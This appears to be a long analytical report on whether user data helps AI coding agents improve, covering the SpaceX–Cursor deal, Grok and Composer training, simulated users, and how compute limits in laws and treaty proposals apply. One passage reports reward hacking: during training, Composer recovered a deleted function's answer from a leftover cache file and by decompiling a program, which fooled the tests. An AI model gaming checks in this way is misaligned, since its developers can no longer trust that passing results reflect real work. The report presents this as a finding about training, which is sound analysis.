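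Recent growth figures cast doubt on the premise that a lead in users helps a product extend that lead. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June, far ahead of its rivals, but hardly moved for most of July. TickerTrends measured growth of 5.2% for Claude Code and 20.8% for Codex in the four weeks to 10 August. If more sessions quickly made a better product, Claude Code would be expected to pull further ahead, but Codex grew four times as fast. One summer isn't decisive, and 虎嗅网 offers a more ordinary explanation, that Claude Code had already won over the developers who were easiest to convert and Codex gained access to ChatGPT's users when OpenAI merged the two products.

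Cursor's head start in user data, however, did not stop Anthropic, a supplier with a stronger base model, from overtaking it. Cursor had been collecting developers' reactions since before Claude Code existed, and in February its annualised revenue was above $2 billion, close to Claude Code's. By August Claude Code had grown sixfold. As 宋 describes it, Cursor built its business on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then these suppliers began selling coding agents themselves. Anthropic could use its own models in Claude Code, while Cursor had to pay for them.

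### The largest bet on user data

SpaceX and Cursor signed a partnership agreement on 19 April 2026. SpaceX would provide computing power, and Cursor would provide staff, datasets, workflows, prompts and software. SpaceX also received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it chose not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion, which The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* breaks down into a $1.5 billion break-up fee and another $8.5 billion. PitchBook's analyst note *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) points out that the option protected SpaceX from paying the other $50 billion if the partnership did not improve its models.

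xAI already had a model for coding. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that it had released grok-code-fast-1, which it designed for code editors, the year before. It did not have a widely used editor of its own. SpaceX's prospectus, as 宋 summarises it, describes software development as an unusually good source of training data, because it involves structured data, frequent interaction between people and AI, quick feedback and results that a computer can test. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* adds that SpaceX expected developers' requests and design decisions to help improve Grok. The last of the prospectus's reasons cuts both ways, since a company can also train on code without users if a computer can test the results.

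Kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) argues that SpaceX had to buy Cursor because a licence would not have worked. It compares the deal with Facebook's payments to Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Facebook could license Midjourney's models, use them in its own products and train its own models in the meantime. With Cursor, Kwokchain says, "You can't separate the model and the product." A licence might cover the model, but once it expired SpaceX would lose the product it needs to learn how the next model should change. This is also the best answer to the objection that SpaceX did buy the input rivals supposedly cannot buy. Stored sessions are for sale at some price, and the April agreement already included datasets, but a company can get a continuing supply of reactions to its own new models only from a product that people use.

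SpaceX announced in June that it would go ahead with buying Cursor, and it completed the purchase on 14 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). It paid in shares, and the price was nearly five times the $12.7 billion that its AI segment had spent on capital investment in 2025. Most of that investment was for computing capacity, which SpaceX already had in abundance.

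The $60 billion price covered more than Cursor's data. It also covered a business with over $2 billion in annualised revenue, $2.7 billion in cash and a team that had built a competitive agent. Investors were discussing a valuation of $50 billion in the same month that SpaceX signed the agreement, so SpaceX paid a premium of about a fifth, and any buyer of a whole company would expect to pay some premium. The $50 billion presumably includes the value of the data to Cursor itself, but the deal does not show how much.

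Cursor's motives are at least as informative. It wanted more computing power, even though it already had the users and an online training system. If training on users worked well without larger training runs, Cursor was better placed than almost anyone to show it. In May it announced that it was working with SpaceXAI on "a significantly larger model from scratch", with ten times as much total compute, according to Digital Applied (2026). When the purchase closed, Cursor emphasised its access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

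SpaceX had the opposite problem. PitchBook observes that vast computing capacity and live data from the social network X had not made xAI competitive with the leading developers. Musk seems to have agreed, telling Cursor's staff on the day the purchase closed that the AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. SpaceX wanted Cursor's users and Cursor wanted SpaceX's chips, which suggests that both considered user data valuable but neither acted as if it could replace a larger training run.

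### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5, the partnership's first large model, was released on 8 July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how users worked with codebases and software tools. The model could learn from both the existing software in this data and developers' interactions with agents.

An amount like this is plausible. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle of Composer's live training, and at 5 billion per cycle, it would collect a trillion in about six weeks. But users write very little of the text in a session, as the login example showed, so trillions of tokens may contain only billions of tokens of human judgement, or fewer.

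Some of the agent text may also come from competitors' models, because Cursor lets customers choose models from other companies. If SpaceXAI and Cursor included those sessions, Grok 4.5 could have learned from Claude's or GPT's solutions as well as from users. Cursor gives no breakdown by model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a company would get if its users had worked only with its own agent.

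Training on this much data is also not cheap. Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it uses 50 billion of them and trained on 3 trillion tokens of Cursor data (both guesses), the rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{12}) = 9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. That is about 450,000 times the earlier estimate for one pass over Tencent's user examples. The developers could have kept the total constant by leaving out the same amount of other text, so user data does not strictly require a larger run. But this is a very different use of it from the small, frequent updates that Cursor describes for Composer.

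Cursor describes using difficult constructed problems for reinforcement learning, rather than users' reactions. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor writes that many problems had to be too hard even for the leading models, because a model learns nothing new from tasks it can already do. Silver and Sutton's warning about static procedures does not obviously apply here, since the agents that build the tasks improve along with the models.

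Grok 4.5 did well for its price but was not the best coding model. It solved 64.7% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It scored 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but did not lead there either. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8, a smaller Anthropic model, on several tests and costs $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8. The Information reported that Musk called it "roughly comparable" to the older Opus 4.7 but much faster.

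It also used unusually few output tokens. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* reports under 16,000 per task on SWE-Bench Pro, about 4.2 times fewer than Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence for an effect of user data. A model might learn to be brief from users, who dislike waiting, but developers can also get the same result in simulation by penalising long answers.

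Cursor left Grok 4.5's CursorBench result out of the comparison, disclosing that an earlier copy of its own codebase had accidentally ended up in the training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size. The omission is unfortunate because CursorBench is built from real Cursor sessions, so training on such sessions should help most there. Cursor has removed the code from the data for future models and is revising the benchmark.

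Even a clean result would not have shown how much the user data contributed, because several other things also changed. Musk said that a model called V9-Medium, which also trained on Cursor data, had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the Grok model then in use. AIxploria does not identify it as Grok 4.5, but the timing and the focus on coding fit. Grok 4.5 also trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and new reinforcement learning tasks, with help from Cursor's researchers. Any of these could have made it better than earlier Grok models. Its deficit against Fable 5 is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that user data is worth little or that Anthropic has more of it.

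The release also makes it harder to test a narrower version of the argument. In June, IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that Cursor's advantage "compounds over time" because Composer has only one job, while larger developers have to make sure that better coding does not make their models worse at something else. Three weeks later, Grok 4.5 was released, trained on a deliberately broader mix of data that included research papers and other office work. The specialised approach continues too, as Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size.

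A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the Cursor data and once with an equal amount of other code, and compare the results on tasks from outside Cursor. SpaceXAI could do this with a small model at modest cost, but neither it nor Cursor has published such a comparison. Grok has come much closer to the leading models since SpaceX gained access to Cursor's users, but SpaceX gained Cursor's researchers at the same time, so Grok's later scores don't show how much the data helped. On GDPval, a test of professional work in many occupations, Cursor gives Grok 4.7 a rating of 1,695, compared with 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra and 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the usual Elo scale, the 40-point gap between Grok and Fable means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 56% of the time.

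## The case that capability comes from base models and simulated tasks

Too many things changed at once in Grok's training to tell how much Cursor's user data helped. Cursor's Composer models are easier to interpret because Cursor has published how it trained them, and little of its account involves live users.

This record supports the view that pretraining gives a model its knowledge of code, and simulated training teaches it to finish long tasks. On this view, training on users' reactions comes last and adjusts the product, for instance how often the agent asks questions or how long its answers are. If this is right, a competitor with a better base model and harder simulated tasks can overtake a company that has more users.

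The main reason to believe that capability comes from base models and simulated tasks is that agents can learn hard tasks more easily in simulation than from live users. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task only 2% of the time. In simulation, a developer can let it try the same task 128 times, and the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. A company learning from live users would fail 49 of them, on average, for each success, so users mostly give feedback on work that the model can already do. Even Jackson and colleagues, who built Cursor's live training for Composer, call simulated environments the primary way to train such models.

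### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor compared it with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on knowledge of software libraries, on reconstructing a file after many edits, and on predicting Cursor's private code. Kimi came first on library knowledge and DeepSeek on the other two, but Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as agents because reinforcement learning changes agent abilities so much that the early scores predict little.

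The first training stage was continued pretraining on a large mix of data, mostly code. Cassano described it to Sequoia Capital as almost the scale of pretraining. To test whether this stage helps reinforcement learning, Cursor gave three copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three copies of a much smaller model, but it fits the idea that knowledge from pretraining limits what later training can achieve.

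The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulation. Composer made several attempts at each task, and Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. Composer used the same tools as in the real product, connected to a separate copy of Cursor's production servers. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, and one cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of them. As training went on, Cursor gave more weight to harder tasks.

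Cursor found that Composer's average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds both rose during simulated training. If reinforcement learning only made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, as some researchers argue, only the average score should have risen. The training therefore seems to have let Composer solve problems it couldn't solve before.

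Cursor also wrote rewards for things that matter to users, such as clear communication and finishing the items on a to-do list. One of them penalises effort:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so each further unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before. With the invented values $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the penalty for an extra unit after 99 units is a tenth of what it is at the start. This pushes the agent to handle easy requests quickly and leaves it room to think about hard ones. The formula assumes that delays annoy users more on small jobs, but applying it doesn't require any user reactions.

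The table compares the base model with the two Composer models that Cursor built on it. All the Composer scores, and the main scores for Kimi, come from Cursor's own tests.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% (Moonshot reports 73.0%) | 47.3% (Moonshot reports 50.8%) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% on a harder version, where Composer 2 scored 52.2% | 79.8% | 69.3% |

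Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mainly of isolated bug fixes, it scored 9 points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi but less than 1 point above Moonshot's own figure. Kimi could evidently already fix such bugs in a setup that suited it. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Multilingual and a similar benchmark, and has a much shorter description. Cursor's training therefore seems to have helped most with large, vaguely described tasks and with using Cursor's own tools. It is unclear how much each training stage contributed, because Cursor gives no score for Composer 2 between stages.

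In the A/B test, live training made Composer 1.5's edits about 2% more likely to persist. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench, 17 points below Composer 2. The two measures are not comparable, but the large gap between the models' scores fits the view that new models bring bigger advances than live training does.

### Where user data enters

Neither of Composer 2's two stages uses live reactions as a reward. Records of use can still enter in other ways:

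| Part of the process | What Cursor used | Possible role of users |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the base model | Tests of library knowledge, file history and private code | The library questions came from turns in which earlier Composer models had to look something up. |
| Continued pretraining | Mostly code, plus web data | Unclear, and potentially large |
| Simulated tasks | Problems set in working copies of codebases | The mix of tasks reflects the most common uses. |
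| Reward | Correctness, style, communication and effort | Staff add rewards when they see bad habits during training. |
| CursorBench | Sessions of Cursor's own engineers | The engineers are themselves users. |

Most of this requires some users, but not millions. A company can learn the most common kinds of request from a sample of sessions, and Cursor needed only its engineering team to supply a benchmark. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that Cursor buys no training environments from specialist vendors, because GitHub has a very large number of codebases that a model can turn into working environments.

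The sceptic's case is weakest on continued pretraining. Cassano agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Cursor could train at nearly pretraining scale because of its unusual access to coding data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the data for this stage of Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. If much of it came from customers' sessions, users contributed far more to Composer than the list of rewards suggests. Composer's record is therefore good evidence that users' live reactions were not the main source of its ability, but much weaker evidence that their stored sessions were not.

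### More tasks on the same base

Composer 2.5 gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same Kimi base as Composer 2. It scored about 6 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, 8 higher on Terminal-Bench and 11 higher on the harder CursorBench. A better base model cannot explain these gains. Cursor attributes them to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks. (The hints described earlier are among the new methods.)

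Cursor needed the extra tasks because Composer had begun to solve most of the existing ones. One way to make a new task is to have an agent remove one feature from a codebase with many tests, while keeping everything else working. Composer then has to write the feature again, and the original tests show whether it succeeded. Such a task is based on real software but needs no record of anyone using an agent.

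One problem with this method is that a model can recover the answer instead of solving the task. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled a program to recover the interface it was supposed to rebuild. Tests that check only whether the feature works accept both tricks, so Cursor had to find them with separate monitoring tools. Simulated tasks are easy to produce in large numbers, but people still have to check what the model learns from them.

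Cursor also states that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Kimi's original training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute on top of it. This changes the sceptic's argument somewhat. Starting from Kimi saved Cursor the original training, but a competitor who downloads Kimi would still need the compute for the later training.

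Earlier models can do some of the preparation for this training. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Composer 1.5 set up Composer 2's training environments. One agent reads a codebase, proposes ten commands that should run if the software is installed correctly, and describes what each should print. A second agent receives three of these commands and tries to make them work. It installs missing packages and, if necessary, invents image files, database tables or user accounts. Cursor keeps the environment if all three commands produce the expected output, and discards it after five failed rounds.

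Composer 2 scored 14 points higher than Composer 1.5 on Terminal-Bench, which includes tests of this kind of setup work, so Jain and colleagues expect it to prepare better environments for its successor. The result is a feedback loop in which a better model produces better training material for the next one. Supporters of user data describe a similar loop, but this one uses existing code and computing power instead of data from customers. The product still contributed, since Jain and colleagues got the idea from a feature that prepares cloud environments for Cursor's users.

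### Grok 4.6 and the competition on Cursor's own tasks

The training of Grok 4.6, released five weeks after Grok 4.5, relied heavily on model-generated material. SpaceXAI first extended the additional training run with engineering data and selected model-generated data on reasoning and technical concepts. Grok 4.5 then redid the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, and model-based checks removed the faulty ones. Finally, SpaceXAI used reinforcement learning on constructed tasks such as speeding up low-level code, building websites and doing computer-aided design.

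Compared with Grok 4.5, the new model gained 12 points on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and 10 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but only 3 on CursorBench. If data from Cursor's users had caused the improvement, the gain on CursorBench would probably have been larger, since its tasks come from Cursor sessions. However, Grok 4.5's CursorBench score may have been inflated by the copy of Cursor's codebase in its training data.

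User data may also have reached Grok 4.6 indirectly. Grok 4.5 was trained on Cursor data, and the examples it generated for Grok 4.6 could pass on some of what it had learned. SpaceXAI also does not say where the engineering data came from. Its account shows that a developer can improve a model quickly with generated material, but not that the developer could have started without users.

The current ranking on CursorBench 4.1 is better evidence against an advantage unique to Cursor. Cursor lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon first, at 65.4%, and models from Google and Anthropic fill the top ten places. Neither company owns Cursor's records, and Musk counted Google as only half a member of the group with enough coding data. The ranking suggests that a company can build the best model for the work Cursor's users do without training on Cursor's whole user base. It doesn't prove that users are unnecessary,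 because Google and Anthropic both have coding products of their own.

### Can a model play the user?

If simulated tasks can replace most real ones, the remaining advantage of a user base is that it shows how real users behave, including how they state goals badly, change them and complain. Researchers have begun to simulate this behavior too, using the public collections of sessions.

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from recorded sessions. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public sources and kept those with a recoverable codebase, a clear goal and a result they could check. Only 109, or about 1%, became tasks.

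Wu and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user, giving it a description of the original user's goals, constraints and reasons for intervening. Replaying the user's old messages would make little sense, because a new agent will not make the same mistakes as the one in the recording. After each turn by the agent, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message to ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or point to something outside the code. A separate model grades the final code against a fixed list of goals, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1.

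Four people then compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so the judges may have done slightly better than guessing, but not much better.

Among seven agents, those with higher pass rates also needed less correction. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs and received 1.38 corrections per run, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and received 2.17. A softer hint counts as a fifth of a correction. This fits the view that general capability already removes much of what annoys users, but seven models are a small sample, and some of their developers had large user bases.

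### Training on simulated conversations

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated conversations, using a system called AutoInteract. They first built simulated users from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' public collection of real conversations. A language model received the start of a conversation and wrote the user's next message. A second model compared this message with the real one on features such as intent, length and tone, and an optimiser rewrote the first model's instructions to bring the two messages closer. The team also profiled each real user's habits, such as how vague or demanding they were, and generated variations of these profiles.

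The second phase turned programming tasks that already had tests into conversations. The simulated user knew the correct solution but was not supposed to give it away, and revealed the requirements over several messages. AutoInteract kept a conversation only if it was realistic and suitably difficult, meaning that the model in training scored at most 40% on it and a stronger model scored at least 70%. Otherwise, it revised the conversation up to five times. In one case, the rejected first version pointed straight to the code that needed changing, the second left out so much that even the stronger model scored too low, and the third restored enough evidence to pass.

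Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to write the final answer in these conversations, using the original tests as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original tasks, which state everything in one message.

| Model and training | LiveCodeBench-Pro | Multi-turn version | SWE-Together runs passed | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no further training | 36.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
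| Original tasks | 37.1% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| Simulated conversations | 42.8% | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| 27 billion parameters, no further training | 60.9% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| Original tasks | 61.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
| Simulated conversations | 60.8% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

The clearest gain is on the multi-turn version of LiveCodeBench-Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Training on simulated conversations raised the larger model's score from 37.2% to 50.6%, while training on the original tasks hardly changed it. But the team generated this test with the same kinds of conversation it used for training, which gave models trained on simulated conversations an advantage.

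SWE-Together is a more independent test, and the results are less impressive. The larger model improved from 34.9% to 38.5%, or from 76 to 84 successful runs out of 218, which could easily be chance. The test also overlaps somewhat with training, because 48 of its 109 tasks come from SWE-chat, the source of the simulated users.

The method is meant to improve work with people, but the last column shows that both models needed more corrections after training on simulated conversations than before. The larger model also needed more than its counterpart trained on the original tasks. The smaller model solved over three times as many tasks as before, and it may have received more corrections because it now got far enough to be worth correcting. That explanation doesn't work for the larger model, which solved only slightly more tasks.

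Li and colleagues also removed parts of AutoInteract to see which ones mattered for the smaller model. The average below combines all three benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 34.0 |
| One fixed description of a user, with nothing learned from real sessions | 32.0 |
| Each task in a single message | 28.2 |
| A model's judgement in place of running the tests when selecting data | 25.0 |

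Real sessions contributed only 2 points, while using conversations at all contributed nearly 6 and running the tests 9. This supports the sceptic's case, because if this kind of training hardly needs real sessions, a small public collection could largely replace a large user base. The result would be more persuasive if real people had judged the trained models, since a benchmark with a simulated user may not measure everything a model learns from a more realistic training partner.

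### What the simulated user leaves out

AutoInteract's simulated users shape the request, but tests determine the reward, which keeps the model from learning to please an unrealistic user. The experiment therefore did not try to simulate the judgements Cursor collects from live users, such as whether an explanation was confusing or an edit went too far. Tests cannot make these judgements, and even the sceptic accepts that live users are useful for them.

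If a simulated user did give the reward, its mistakes would matter much more because, unlike the noise in live data, they would not average out. Suppose real users would keep 60% of a certain kind of edit, but the simulated user keeps 40%. The estimate would settle near 60% with more live sessions but near 40% with more simulated ones, and training on the simulated sessions would steer the agent away from edits that most people wanted.

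Some likely errors in simulated users are already known. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model playing a user tends to be unusually cooperative and well organised, and that better assistants can make worse simulated users. The simulated user in SWE-Together cannot interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit a file or look at the screen, as real users do. When Wu and colleagues measured how fully it passed on the original user's requests, it scored between 0.71 and 0.74 out of 1, so a noticeable part of what people had asked for never reached the agent.

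The public sessions also have gaps. Wu and colleagues had to discard 99% of theirs, and their method works best when the goal is clear and the result can be checked, although an agent most needs to understand the user when a request is ambiguous. Public collections also contain little private code, and they become outdated. Cursor regularly updates CursorBench because developers keep changing what they delegate. The median task has more than doubled in size since the first version, and people now ask agents to monitor experiments and analyse data. A competitor without users could build simulated ones from last year's public sessions, but would need new sessions to notice such a change.

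## The case that a compute limit still covers learning from users

Supporters of compute limits can argue that companies can't avoid the limits by training on user data. Training on user reactions changes a model's weights, just as training on simulated tasks does, and both take computation. A company also needs a good model before it can learn from users, which usually requires a large pretraining run, and then it needs enough chips to serve those users. A regulator can count the operations used in pretraining and later updates, and can track the chips.

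Most of this argument is sound. Laws in the EU, California and New York count training done after release, and so do the most detailed proposals for a ban. But a regulator who knows exactly how many operations a company used still doesn't know how much the company's model learned from users.

### What existing laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The company that provides the model must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute over the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same company later does to it, before or after release. Many small updates therefore count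 in the same way as one large update. If a model starts below the limit, the company has to keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company might argue that later updates are exempt, because recital 111 of the Act describes total training compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". This argument would be weak for Cursor's method, because Cursor finishes training each checkpoint before deploying it.

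It is less clear whether a company must count the operations an agent used to write text for a customer if the company later trains on that text. The guidelines require companies to count the operations that generated any non-public synthetic data used in training, including data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. The agent's part of a private session fits this description because it is non-public text from a model. But the Commission was probably thinking of text that a company generates for training, and the customer's session would have taken place anyway.

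Counting the compute used to generate the sessions can raise the total slightly or enormously. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a company trains on every session, counting generation adds a third to the total, which is close to the 30% error that the Commission allows in these estimates. If the company trains on one session in a hundred and has to count the other 99 as discarded data, the total rises from 6 operations per parameter for each training token to 206, or about 34 times as much. It seems more sensible to count only the sessions the company used, since it didn't run the others to get training data.

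The guidelines also do not require a company to count the compute used to train a reward model, so it could train a separate model to predict users' reactions and leave that compute out. The company does not have to count the training of a parent model in distillation either, so if an agent learns from sessions in which customers used a competitor's model, the competitor's training run does not add to the agent's total.

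*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has a higher limit of $10^{26}$ operations. Its total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Both laws require developers to publish information about models above the limit, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

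Neither definition mentions synthetic data or text generated for customers. Reinforcement learning normally includes generating the attempts it scores, so a regulator could argue that the computing used in live sessions counts as part of the training. A company could answer that it used that computing to serve customers and would have needed it even without training.

The rules differ more when a company builds on another company's model, as Cursor did with Kimi. In the EU, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Composer 2.5 would easily pass that threshold if Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Kimi's original training, as estimated earlier.

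California counts both companies' training towards the model's total, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more compute than the limit. If one company used $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a base model and another used $6 \times 10^{25}$ to improve it, the finished model would be above the limit but neither company would be a frontier developer. New York's wording is the same. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, DWT, adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not covered either.

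For the largest developers, it may hardly matter whether training on user data counts toward the limit. If pretraining alone takes a model past the limit, its developer already has the extra duties. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

### Proposals for a ban

These laws add duties but let a developer continue training. A ban would restrict learning from users much more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. The draft has three limits:

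- above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a training run needs advance approval and monitoring;
- above $10^{23}$ FLOP, post-training is illegal;
- above $10^{24}$ FLOP, any training run is illegal.

Post-training here means any training after a model's pretraining, and all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues included a separate limit for it because the weights of many powerful models are already public. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they can try to prevent large modifications to them. Of the eight international proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only theirs bans post-training above a numerical threshold.

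The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. This definition clearly covers live training on users. The draft does not specify whether the compute used to generate text for customers counts towards the total.

The larger problem is that the limits apply to each run. If every five-hour update to Composer is a separate run, all of them may be small enough to need no approval. If the whole series is one run, the developer has to submit all its training data before starting, which is impossible because users have not produced the data yet. The draft forbids owners to move chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but its article on training has no rule against splitting a run. Negotiators could fix this by applying the limits to the total compute of all updates to the same model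 over a fixed period and letting inspectors check the data as it arrives.

Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations. A company that serves millions of requests could hardly operate with so few chips, so inspectors would at least know where its training takes place. The inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary service, which may be harder when a company switches between them every few hours.

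In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre proposes banning models that exceed either $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in operation. The second figure is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if that seemed safe.

Aguirre's definition of training compute, in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, is the broadest. It covers all the computation that could have changed the finished model, including preparing its data. If some of the data came from another model, that model's training compute counts too. The compute used to generate text for a customer therefore counts once a company trains on that text. A company that trained its agent on customers' sessions with Claude would also have to add Claude's training compute, which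 the EU's guidelines leave out.

However, Aguirre stops tracing the computation back wherever a person has significantly changed the input. In the login example, the developer told the agent to restore a test it had rewritten. If that instruction is a significant change, the computation behind the agent's mistake may no longer count, while a session in which the user accepted everything would count in full. The total could thus be lower for the sessions in which users contributed most.

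| Rule | Limit | Effect of passing it | Does text generated for a customer count once a company trains on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Extra duties | Probably, as non-public synthetic data |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Extra duties | Not addressed |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Extra duties from 2027 | Not addressed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for post-training | Ban | Not addressed |
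| Aguirre's proposal | $10^{27}$ FLOP, or $10^{20}$ FLOP per second in operation | Ban | Yes, back to the last significant change by a person |

### Three counts

For three cases, the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the share of these limits that learning from users would take up.

The smallest case is Tencent's completion tool. By the earlier estimate, Dong and colleagues needed about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations for one pass over their 50,000 user examples.

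The second case is Composer's live training. Jackson and colleagues report that each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users. Assume that this means 5 billion, that Cursor trains on all of them once, and that the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as Kimi does. One cycle then takes

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) \approx 10^{21}$$

operations. With a cycle every five hours, there are 1,752 in a year, for a total of about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$.

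The third is pretraining on stored sessions. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* puts the Cursor data in that model's training at trillions of tokens. For a single trillion, and an assumed 100 billion active parameters, the cost is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. The earlier estimate for Grok 4.5 assumed half as many active parameters and three times as much data, and came to $9 \times 10^{23}$.

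| Training on users | Operations | Share of the EU's limit | Share of California's limit | Share of MIRI's post-training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's 50,000 examples | $2 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.00002% | 0.000002% | 0.002% |
| One Composer cycle | $10^{21}$ | 0.01% | 0.001% | 1% |
| A year of Composer cycles | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 17% | 1.7% | 1,700% |
| One trillion tokens of sessions | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 6% | 0.6% | 600% |

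Live training can therefore be large enough to matter. If a base model of Composer's size took $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, it would start just below the EU's limit and pass it after about seven months of live updates. Jackson and colleagues also discuss 10- to 100-fold increases in the amount of text that coding models process for users. If Cursor trained on ten times as much of this text, a year of updates would exceed the EU's limit even without counting the base model. The true totals could be up to twice as high for very long sessions.

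MIRI's limits would have a much stronger effect if the updates counted toward a single total. Composer would then need approval after about two days of live training and reach the ban after about three weeks. Tencent could repeat its training on user examples about 50,000 times before reaching the same ban.

### What the count does not measure

All three totals depend on the size of the model and the length of the text, neither of which is a good measure of how much information the users supplied.

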